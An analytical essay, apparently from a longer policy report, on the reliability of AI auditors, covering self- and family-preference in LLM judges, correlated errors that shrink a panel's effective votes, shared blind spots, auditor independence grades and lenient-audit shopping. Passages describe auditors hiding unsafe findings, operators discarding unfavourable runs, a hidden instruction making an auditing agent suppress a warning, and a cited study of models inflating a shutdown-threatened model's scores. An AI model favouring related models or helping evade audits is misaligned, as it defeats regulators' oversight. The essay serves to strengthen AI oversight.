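When people vote instead of receiving advice, the less informed members of a group must decide how far to defer to an expert. Morton and Tyran (2014), in *Corruption in Committees*, studied this with 162 participants in Copenhagen. Most groups had one expert and two less informed members. Each member received a signal about which of two boxes held a prize, then voted for a box or abstained. A tie led to a random choice. The group gained 30 points for choosing the right box and lost 70 for choosing the wrong one.

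For the first 30 rounds, everyone wanted to find the prize. In each of the next 30, the expert had a 10% or 35% chance of being biased towards one box regardless of the evidence. The bias was equally likely to favour either box, and the others could not tell whether the expert was biased. The computer forced biased experts to vote for their box, so the experiment measured how people respond to the risk of corruption, not how easily they become corrupt.

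The table gives the less informed members' abstention rates over the last 15 rounds of each half. The last two columns are calculated from the design. They show how often the group would be right in the second half if the expert decided alone, and how often it would be right if everyone voted according to their signals.

| Accuracy of expert / others | Chance that expert is biased | Abstention before | Abstention after | Correct if expert decides | Correct if all vote |
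|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.65 | 10% | 96% | 99% | 86% | 81% |
| 0.90 / 0.65 | 35% | 87% | 75% | 76% | 77% |
| 0.83 / 0.79 | 10% | 57% | 47% | 80% | 89% |
| 0.83 / 0.79 | 35% | 26% | 18% | 71% | 86% |

People deferred to a much better expert even when there was a one-in-three chance that the expert was biased. This did little harm, because their own signals were so poor that voting would have raised the group's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Deference did more harm when the expert was only slightly better. With a 10% chance of bias, the less informed members still abstained nearly half the time, although the group's accuracy would have risen from 80% to 89% if everyone had voted.

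Morton and Tyran conclude that a small risk of corruption can help, because people who defer too much begin to use their own information. They found that this benefit did not make up for the damage when corruption was more likely. Even at the lower risk, the gain was probably small. In the third row, if the two members abstained independently, the group would be right 83% of the time without corruption and 82% with it. If abstention had stayed at 57%, the group would have been right 81% of the time with corruption.

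The evidence for the change in behaviour is also weaker than the table suggests. The rounds without corruption always came first, so some of the fall in abstention could be due to experience. In the first half, the two sets of groups with accuracies of 0.83 and 0.79 played the same game, yet abstained 57% and 26% of the time, a larger difference than any effect of corruption. Morton and Tyran's tests treat each vote as independent, although the same three people stayed together throughout, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

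Voters can also be biased because they are mistaken, even if they gain nothing from the wrong answer. Morton, Piovesan and Tyran (2019), in *The Dark Side of the Vote*, found that telling such voters which answer was popular helped when a minority was biased and did harm when a majority was. Most voters also failed to draw the right conclusion from information about which answers had succeeded elsewhere, which in theory should have corrected the bias. If most auditors on a panel share a bias, a running tally of their votes could therefore mislead the few who do not.

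A shared expert opinion can be a problem even if nobody is biased. In the voting experiment in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017), all members wanted the same outcome. Each had a private signal and also heard a more accurate one from an expert, which the paper calls a "double-edged sword". If everyone follows the expert, the private signals don't affect the vote, and it contains no more information than the expert's opinion. A regulator that wants independent judgments should therefore collect the auditors' reports before showing them a common expert assessment.

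### Sharing evidence before a decision

Laboratory committees often make better decisions than theory predicts when their members can talk before voting. In an experiment by Breitmoser and Valasek, participants received private signals, sent each other yes-or-no messages and then voted, under either majority rule or unanimity. They mostly told the truth and correctly expected others to do so. Their decisions were better than the equilibrium predictions, even when those predictions allowed for a dislike of lying.

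The rest of the improvement came from how people voted. They greatly overestimated the chance that their own vote would decide the outcome, and voted sincerely where a strategic voter would not have. Breitmoser and Valasek attribute both the honest messages and the sincere votes to people drawing stronger conclusions from evidence than Bayes' theorem justifies. In the theory of unanimity, members exchange honest messages only if the voting rule gives them a reason to. The theory may therefore understate what majority rule can achieve with human members.

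Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini tested their own theory of protests in a laboratory and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some participants played citizens whose protests could inform a policy maker with different interests. Sharing signals in groups before deciding whether to protest changed the citizens' decisions and reduced the damage from a large conflict of interest, so policy makers chose better. These results agree with their theory but are less informative about well-informed auditors who all lean towards approval, for whom conferring can backfire.

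### From students to AI auditors

Much of the honesty in these experiments comes from the senders' own dislike of lying. An AI auditor's reports depend on its training and instructions, and whether language models favour related systems when they act as judges is a separate empirical question. An operator can also withhold an unfavourable run without writing anything false, so a dislike of lying offers less protection than when a student must choose between a true message and a false one.

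AI auditors may not exaggerate as naively as people do in experiments. Minozzi and Woon's decision-makers could correct for exaggeration because advisers did not fully adjust to the correction. But an operator that knows how the regulator discounts scores can try many versions of an auditor and choose the one with the most favourable result after the discount. The discount may then have no effect, as with Liu and Sinchaisri's adviser.

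Laboratory conditions also make it unusually easy for decision-makers to learn. Vespa and Wilson, like Lai and colleagues, showed participants the truth after each round of their main games, so they could check the advice against it. A regulator seldom gets such feedback unless it plants test cases. The researchers also told participants each adviser's bias in advance, while a real auditor may have undisclosed clients or shares.

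The findings about decision-makers probably apply more directly, because people at a regulator or on a company's board still read the reports. They may sensibly discount one auditor but miss what a disagreement about misuse implies about the same auditors' scores for accidents. Software could do that calculation, since the correction in Vespa and Wilson's third version takes only a few additions and divisions. But the software would have to be given the direction in which each auditor exaggerates, and those directions would have to differ.

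The low stakes in these experiments are another reason for caution. Lai and colleagues' participants earned the equivalent of about $28 on average for 50 rounds, and a successful lie was worth $5 in the fifth version of Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues' experiment. A developer may gain millions from an approval. Honesty declined over repeated games, and advisers who distrusted their rivals responded more sharply to payoffs. These findings suggest that honesty observed at low stakes would be a weak safeguard in a competitive audit market.

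## Favouritism in AI auditors

An AI auditor's bias can come from its training or from its operator's instructions. Most research on bias from training concerns *AI judges*, language models that score other models' answers. A judge has a *self-preference* if it overrates its own answers, and a *family preference* if it overrates those of other models from the same developer or model family. Scoring answers is a smaller task than auditing a model, but an AI auditor does this kind of scoring whenever it decides whether a model's behaviour in a test was acceptable.

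### Separating favouritism from quality

A judge may rate its own model family highly because that family is better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can badly distort a measure of bias. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of families' answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). A family's *support* from a judge is the share of comparisons it wins, where ties and verdicts that change with the order count as half a win.

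Favouritism can be measured as the support a judge gives its own family minus the average support it gives the other three, but this difference can also reflect the strength of the family's answers. Across the four families, the difference had a correlation of 0.95 with answer strength. It makes Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's look neutral, but the other judges also gave Qwen the most support and Yi the least.

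Awuni and colleagues instead hold the answers fixed and change the judge. Let $P(j,c)$ be the support that judge $j$ gives family $c$. It equals 0.5, plus a term $b_c$ for the family's strength, plus a term $\gamma_{jc}$ for whatever that particular judge adds or takes away. The corrected measure, or *lift*, is

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f) = \frac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}.$$

The obvious measure equals $\frac{4}{3}(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$, so it includes a family's strength in its estimate of the bias of that family's judge. The table's values of this measure for Llama and Gemma follow from the published support figures.

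| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Obvious measure | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The average of 6.7 points slightly overstates how far a judge is from neutral, because the other judges also favour their own families, which lowers their support for that judge's family. If all four favour their own families equally, a neutral judge would give a family 5 points less support than its own judge does.

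Awuni and colleagues tested whether the lift arises because each judge is especially good at recognising the merits of its own family's answers. Controlling for people's verdicts on 248 of the comparisons did not reduce the lift. On average, judges assigned each word fragment about twice the probability in their own family's answers as in other families' answers. Controlling for this measure of familiarity shrank the lift by 61%, although the researchers caution that this does not prove familiarity causes the bias.

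The judges' inconsistency probably hides some favouritism, because reversed verdicts count as ties, which pulls the lift towards zero. When the answers swapped places, the judges changed their verdict in 55% of cases, and Gemma's judge did so in 79%. A judge with a stable preference that made only random errors would reverse itself at most half the time, so Gemma's judge must often have been choosing whichever answer came first. Among consistent verdicts the average lift was 21 points, but this is not a corrected estimate, because some judges supplied far more of those verdicts than others.

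No judge in this experiment worked for an operator with a stake in the result, so the lift measures bias from training. The models date from 2024, and the prompts were open-ended, with no answers that a computer could check.

### How the bias varies with the judge and the task

Another way to allow for quality is to measure it separately. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected people's ratings of 5,364 answers by nine models, and had the same nine models rate them too. Leaving out some general adjustments, their regression for judge $j$'s score is

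$$\text{score} = \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{same family}],$$

where $S$ is the average human score and each bracket equals 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The term $\delta_j$ allows for a judge that is lenient to everyone, and $\beta_j$ for how closely it follows the human scores. Self-preference is $\gamma_j$ and family preference is $\lambda_j$. If $\delta_j$ is 0, $\beta_j$ is 0.8 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.25, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer that people rated equally, at 0.5.

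GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. The regression uses human scores to adjust for answer quality. If those scores are noisy, it adjusts too little, and a judge that writes better answers than its rivals looks more biased than it is.

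Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using questions with checkable answers. Their judges decided whether an answer met a requirement, such as containing no commas or passing a software test. For requirements that an answer had failed, the researchers counted how often each judge wrongly passed it. They then divided each judge's rate of wrong passes for its own answers by its rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For medical advice, where no program could check the answers, they treated the majority verdict of five judges as correct.

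| Judge | Following instructions | Computer code | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

The same judge can be biased on one task and not on another, so a regulator cannot assume that a bias measured on one task applies to others. Most of the ratios for following instructions are too uncertain to distinguish from 1. GPT-5's ratio of 20 for code is clearly above 1, but its verdicts on code were still accurate overall, with 97% correct. A ratio of 20 could arise if it wrongly passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models'.

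Because a strong programmer's mistakes may be harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues compared answers that were about equally hard for all the judges. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three groups where it could be calculated. This does not rule out a blind spot particular to GPT-5. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing code may misunderstand it again when judging that code, and so pass its own mistake without otherwise favouring itself. In either case, the regulator has the same reason not to rely on a model's verdict on itself.

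Favouritism seems to disappear when a judge has an answer key. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in scientific papers and asked AI systems to review them. Judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, who knew what each error was, then decided whether each review had found it. Compared with the other two judges, the judge from the reviewer's own family credited it with 1.4 percentage points fewer detections on astrophysics papers and 0.2 points fewer on machine-learning papers, a difference indistinguishable from zero. These judges only had to check whether a review mentioned a known error, while Pombal and colleagues' judges had exact requirements but had to work out whether an answer met them. A regulator could use the same approach to test AI auditors on models with implanted flaws, but not in real audits, which have no answer key.

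### Leaving out the auditee's vendor

The simplest remedy is a *vendor-disjoint* panel, which excludes any judge from the company whose model it would assess. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) proposes such panels for ranking models and reports that little family bias remains. The paper tested GPT-4o mini as both candidate and judge on three sets of 40 questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model favoured its own answers over a rival's by 0.04 more than the other vendors' judges did on clinical questions, but by 0.04 less on both legal and drug-interaction questions. Removing judges from the candidate's vendor shifted no model's score by more than 0.016 and changed no ranking.

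These small numbers support exclusion less than they seem to. Apartsin and Aperstein could estimate the bias only while GPT-4o mini was on the panel, so their result shows that this judge had little bias to remove. Averaging also masks bias in a single judge, since a bias of 0.04 in one of three judges moves the average by only 0.013. Exclusion does prevent a vendor's judge from inflating the scores of that vendor's models, however large its bias, but this follows from the design and needs no experiment.

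Excluding a biased auditor can increase the regulator's expected loss if it leaves the panel smaller. Suppose the regulator has three auditors with an accuracy of 0.8, and one comes from the auditee's developer. That auditor misses its own family's flaws 1.54 times as often as other models' flaws, as GPT-5 does on medical advice, so it misses 31% of them instead of 20%. If the regulator keeps all three and follows the majority, its expected loss is 0.20. If it drops the biased auditor, the loss rises to 0.29, because the regulator has to refuse whenever the other two disagree. Dropping the auditor would be better only if it missed more than 62% of its family's flaws, about three times the usual rate. Replacing it with an unbiased auditor from another vendor is the best choice and reduces the loss to 0.17.

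Models from different vendors can still be related. One company may train its model on another's output, and Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that judges also favour models trained on data the judges generated. A panel with no auditors from the auditee's vendor can also consist entirely of that vendor's competitors. If the auditors compare two models side by side, the regulator should exclude auditors from both vendors, because a competitor's judge may favour its own model. If the auditors report only whether one model is "safe" or "unsafe", they make no such comparison, but the competitors may still want the regulator to reject the model.

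### Auditors given an interest

The judges in these experiments were not told to favour anyone, so the results cannot show how an AI auditor would report if its operator gave it an interest. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. A language model plays the adviser, who reports on a number to a receiver. The model is told that its payoff is highest if the receiver overestimates the number by a fixed amount, called the model's bias.

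The original design used five levels of bias and three versions of the instructions. One version only stated the payoffs, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and the third stressed accuracy and honesty. Four models each reported on 200 numbers for every combination of bias and instructions, producing 12,000 messages. The researchers later added four newer models and more versions of the instructions, bringing the total to 39,569 messages.

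In the table, 1 means that a message fully reveals the number, and 0 means that it reveals nothing about it. The last column averages the results for the three original versions of the instructions and leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which often did not follow the required format.

| Bias | Most intervals an equilibrium allows | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
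| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models stated the true number plus their bias, much as people exaggerate in laboratory experiments. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The theory instead predicts vague reports. The messages were almost equally informative whether the instructions stressed honesty or payoffs.

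To correct for such exaggeration, a regulator would need to see an AI auditor's instructions, and could not rely on an instruction to be honest.

The experiment does not show that the models would stay informative if vague messages gave them a lower loss. Its receiver was a statistical rule fitted to the models' own messages, so it corrected for any constant exaggeration. With a bias of 0.12, a model that exaggerated by a constant amount therefore still revealed the number, and its loss was 0.12², or about 0.014. Its average loss would have been 0.050 if it had instead named one of the two intervals in the equilibrium.

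Some models could give vague reports when prompted. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four newer ones, which reason at length before answering, named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages. The older models almost never did. An operator that wanted vague reports could therefore prompt a capable model to give them.

The game has no auditee, so it doesn't measure family preference. A model may also act on a preference that its instructions do not mention. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) describes a study in which models sometimes inflated the scores of another model that faced shutdown.

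### Rivals testing each other

In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, so each auditor was a competitor of the developer it audited. Both companies reported a mix of praise and criticism. Bowman and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. They were more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI praised how Anthropic's Claude models handled conflicting instructions, but criticised how often they declined to answer factual questions.

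Praising a rival goes against a company's own interest, so such praise would normally be more credible than criticism. But each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, so both had a reason to be polite. A rival in a real approval process might not have that reason.

The exercise cannot show how far either company favoured its own models. When one company's tests rate its own models above a rival's, the difference may reflect bias as well as quality, the same problem as with the obvious measure for the four families. To compare the two auditors on the same models, both companies would have had to run the same tests on them, but each mostly used its own tests.

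Even with identical tests, two auditors would not be enough to show which of them was biased. Suppose company X's auditor finds faults in 10% of X's responses and 20% of Y's, while Y's auditor finds them in 15% of both. These figures fit two explanations. The models may be equally good, with Y's auditor neutral and X's auditor favouring X by 10 points. Or Y's models may be worse by 5 points, with each auditor favouring its own company by 5. An auditor from a third company could help decide between these explanations if it had no reason to favour either X or Y.

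Each company also ran its own tests, so any bias could have come from its models' training, its instructions or its staff's choices. A regulator could separate these sources by running the same AI auditor on the same auditee with neutral instructions. If its results differed from the company's by more than chance would explain, the difference would point to the company's instructions or selection of results. If the regulator's runs still showed favouritism when compared with runs of other vendors' auditors, training would be the more likely source. To find out whether the company had discarded unfavourable runs, the regulator would need a complete record of the company's runs, kept by someone else.

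## Errors that AI auditors share

Replacing a biased auditor with one from another vendor removes one source of favouritism, but the new auditor may overlook the same flaws because rival companies build their models in similar ways. Adding honest auditors makes a majority vote more reliable only if the auditors err independently, as Condorcet assumed.

### Why rivals make the same mistakes

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and each pair's errors had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests three causes: training text that overlaps because it comes largely from the public internet, similar training on human feedback, and a similar basic architecture. But part of the correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

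Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because their answers are already fixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, two models with average accuracy, different companies and different architectures agreed on about 40% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture about 8, so most of the agreement did not depend on either.

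Some cases are also hard for everyone. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Eckhardt and Lee had suggested in 1985 that such joint failures occur because certain inputs are difficult for any programmer, even if no two programs share any code.

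### The effective number of auditors

Suppose the errors of $n$ auditors all have the same variance $v$, and every pair of auditors has an error correlation of $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{v}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r],$$

whereas $m$ independent auditors would have a variance of $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of auditors*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

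Nine auditors whose errors have a correlation of $r = 0.5$ count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent auditors. As the panel grows, this effective number approaches $1/r$, so at this correlation a thousand auditors would count as fewer than two independent ones.

The number measures how precisely a panel estimates an average, such as the share of a model's responses that are harmful. It is less reliable for predicting how often the majority is right, because that also depends on how accurate the auditors are and which of them make the same errors.

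### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine language models from seven families. On two datasets, the models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. On a third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items. 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. In a further test, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses. The last column of the table shows how accurate the majority would have been if the models' errors had been independent, after adjusting for how much people disagreed about each item.

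| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentences) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (responses) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, and all nine provided 2.18. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the total to 1.93. Each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

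Reweighting the votes recovered little of the loss. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and by Dawid and Skene's agreement-based method, but neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual majority and a majority of independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Such weights may still give the regulator a better idea of how confident to be. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that a rule that ignores correlation can assign a probability near 1 to the wrong answer, even if it uses the correct accuracy for every judge.

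Some of the errors may have been defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. The comparison with the best single judge is weaker evidence against combining judges than it seems, because a regulator would need items with known answers to identify that judge.

A panel with few effective votes can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labelling for online shops, used 21 judge configurations that were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Kohli's panel, however, pairs from the same family were only about 0.05 more correlated than other pairs. A regulator therefore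 cannot assume that changing vendors will increase independence by a particular amount.

### Capable models err more alike

Better models do not seem to solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Its measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty did not explain much of the trend. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, including models from different companies.

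*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on 400 RewardBench pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Five small open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this difference. Suppose three judges are each right 96% of the time and err independently, but 4% of the key is wrong. Each would appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46. When Hossain and colleagues added random mistakes to the key, their estimates for small models barely changed. Those models make so many real errors that a few false ones caused by the key matter less.

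Combining strong and weak judges increased independence but did not always improve decisions. A panel of six leading models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

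The effective number of judges can rise even while decisions get worse, because a single average correlation may not reveal a group of auditors that fail together. Hossain and colleagues took pairs of responses where judges that tended to favour a response for its position already supported the wrong one, and reversed the correct answers on those pairs. As they reversed more, the majority became less reliable, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

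Making similar mistakes also affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 others on questions without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjustment for the graded models' accuracy (the remaining correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the Qwen model).

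This evidence is correlational, but Kim and colleagues point out that a judge without an answer key accepts any mistake it would have made itself. Excluding the auditee's vendor from the panel would not prevent this if other vendors' models make the same mistakes.

### When the auditor shares the auditee's blind spots

An AI agent that checks invoices might follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's note and suppress a warning. An auditor that uses the same underlying model may follow the instruction too. Ghanem and Al-Bander study such cases by adapting a *common-shock model* that engineers use to calculate how often backup systems fail together.

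Let $D$ be the set of components that the auditee and its auditors share, such as the model, training data, tools and hosting. Each shared component $c$ makes all of them miss a given fault with probability $\gamma_c$. If the components fail independently, the probability that at least one does this is

$$\gamma = 1-\prod_{c\in D}(1-\gamma_c).$$

Otherwise, each of them misses the fault independently with probability $q$. Anyone's overall miss rate is therefore $p = \gamma+(1-\gamma)q$. The fault escapes if the auditee and all $k$ auditors miss it, which has probability

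$$\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,q^{\,k+1}.$$

Adding auditors shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the probability of an undetected fault cannot fall below $\gamma$. With a single auditor that shares no components with the auditee and misses faults independently with probability $p_B$, that probability is $p\,p_B$. If $p\,p_B < \gamma$, this auditor does better than any number of auditors that share components with the auditee.

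The table uses a miss rate of 10% for the auditee and for each auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that shared components cause 90% of a same-family auditor's misses. For an auditor from a different family they use 46%, which they calculate from Kohli's result that nine judges provide roughly two independent votes.

| Who checks the auditee | Faults that escape, according to the model |
|---|---|
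| Nobody | 10% |
| Any number of auditors from the auditee's model family | At least 9.0% |
| One auditor from a different family | 4.9% |
| Any number of auditors from different families | At least 4.6% |
| One fully independent auditor | 1.0% |

With these figures, an independent auditor would beat any number of same-family auditors as long as it caught more than 10% of the faults.

The floors may be much lower. The correlation between pairs of auditors does not determine how often a whole panel fails, and Ghanem and Al-Bander, crediting a comment by Taiko Toeda, treat their floors as upper bounds. They give an alternative model in which faults simply vary in how hard they are to find. Counting the auditee as a reviewer, this model matches the 4.6% case for one and two reviewers, but only 0.94% of faults escape nine reviewers, and the escape rate has no floor.

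Kohli's data suggest that the caution is justified. The nine judges were wrong about 32% of the MNLI items on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.39. Under the common-shock model, all nine should have been wrong about the same items at least 16% of the time, but this happened for only 5% of the items.

The fully independent auditor is also an ideal, since auditors that share no components can still have trouble finding the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander also acknowledge that they chose most of their parameters instead of measuring them, that scores from judging tasks may not carry over to audits, and that their model leaves out false alarms. They propose planting faults in real agents and testing panels of at least three auditors, because the two explanations give the same predictions for smaller panels.

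### Three grades of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every audit disclose any shared components, who controls the auditor, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. Their protocol grades each of these from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the auditee | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee or its operators | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The auditee, which supplies its own account |
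| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider, which holds the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody after an outside witness records it, though the provider could have fabricated it earlier |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No trained component, with a separate route to the data | Only someone who can defeat the secure hardware that produced it |

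An auditor can reach the top grade for components by combining models from several vendors or by using fixed checks that anyone can rerun. If a vendor will not disclose what its system contains, the grade for components cannot exceed 1.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, which Ghanem and Al-Bander call the weakest-link rule, because someone who wants an undeserved "safe" report needs to defeat only one safeguard. A regulator may appoint an auditor with no shared components, but if the operator can erase failures from the logs, the auditor will never see them. The weakest-link rule gives this audit a 1, while an average would give it a 2.3.

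Using the lowest of an audit's three grades as its overall grade works better as a warning than as a measure. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's numerical model, an audit with grades of 1, 3 and 3 finds and reports 52% of the faults of the kind it handles worst. An audit with three grades of 2 has a higher overall grade but finds and reports 46%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades and treat the lowest as a summary. Across the 64 possible combinations of grades, the average overstates protection in 92% of cases and the minimum in 27%, though these figures also depend on the chosen parameters.

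Even perfect grades do not guarantee complete evidence, because an operator could hand over genuine, unaltered records of only its favourable runs. The protocol therefore requires each important record to state which runs or cases it came from and what the operator left out.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a model has a 0.30 probability of being unsafe, and nine honest auditors, each with an accuracy of 0.8, all report "safe". If their errors are independent, the probability falls to less than two in a million. Suppose instead that a shared tool gives all nine the same signal for half of the models they examine, and that they judge the other half independently. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5. The nine reports divide the odds that the model is unsafe by only 4.7, compared with 4 for a single report, and the probability is still 0.08.

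This example exaggerates one feature of real panels. In it, any dissent would prove that the auditors had judged independently, so a 7–2 vote would be stronger evidence than a unanimous one. In Kohli's MNLI test, unanimous verdicts were more reliable, with 90.9% correct compared with 63.1% of split verdicts. But the unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from independent judges would almost never have been wrong.

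Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that pooling several audit reports recovers diagnoses that a single report misses, provided someone can pick out the correct ones. A regulator that only counts "safe" and "unsafe" votes would lose this benefit, since one auditor may have found a flaw that eight others missed.

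Auditors with different interests can still make the same errors. Suppose an honest auditor and a rival's auditor both report "safe". The second report goes against the rival's interest, so it deserves as much weight as the first. After the first report alone, the probability that the model is unsafe is 0.10. The second report lowers it to 0.03 if the two auditors err independently, but leaves it at 0.10 if they share every error. The rival has a reason to expose flaws, but its auditor cannot find a flaw that its tests never trigger.

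Even two auditors built from unrelated components may both hide a flaw if they work for the developer. A regulator that wants protection against both shared incentives and shared errors could choose a rival's auditor that uses different models and tests from the others, then plant flaws to check whether it catches what they miss.

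## Who appoints and pays the auditors, and what they may publish

A regulator can seldom choose auditors freely. The auditee usually picks the auditor, pays its fee, decides what it can examine and has a say in what the auditor publishes. Each of these powers can bias an audit before anyone has tested the system.

### How auditees obtain lenient reports

Suppose half of the available auditors are honest, the other half hide every "unsafe" signal, and the developer knows which are which. If the regulator appoints an auditor at random and it reports "safe", the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 0.30 to 0.22, and the regulator can approve the model. If the developer chooses, it will pick an auditor that hides "unsafe" signals, and the "safe" report leaves the probability at 0.30. When developers choose, auditors have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. They also have little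 reason to test thoroughly, because a developer that already expects a favourable report will prefer the cheapest audit.

Even if every auditor is honest, a developer can mislead the regulator by trying several and publishing only the report it likes. Each honest auditor mistakes an unsafe model for a safe one a fifth of the time. The table assumes that their errors are independent and that the regulator sees a single "safe" report.

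| Audits the developer is willing to try | Chance that an unsafe model gets a "safe" report | Probability of "unsafe" after the published report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.22 |
| 7 | 79% | 0.25 |

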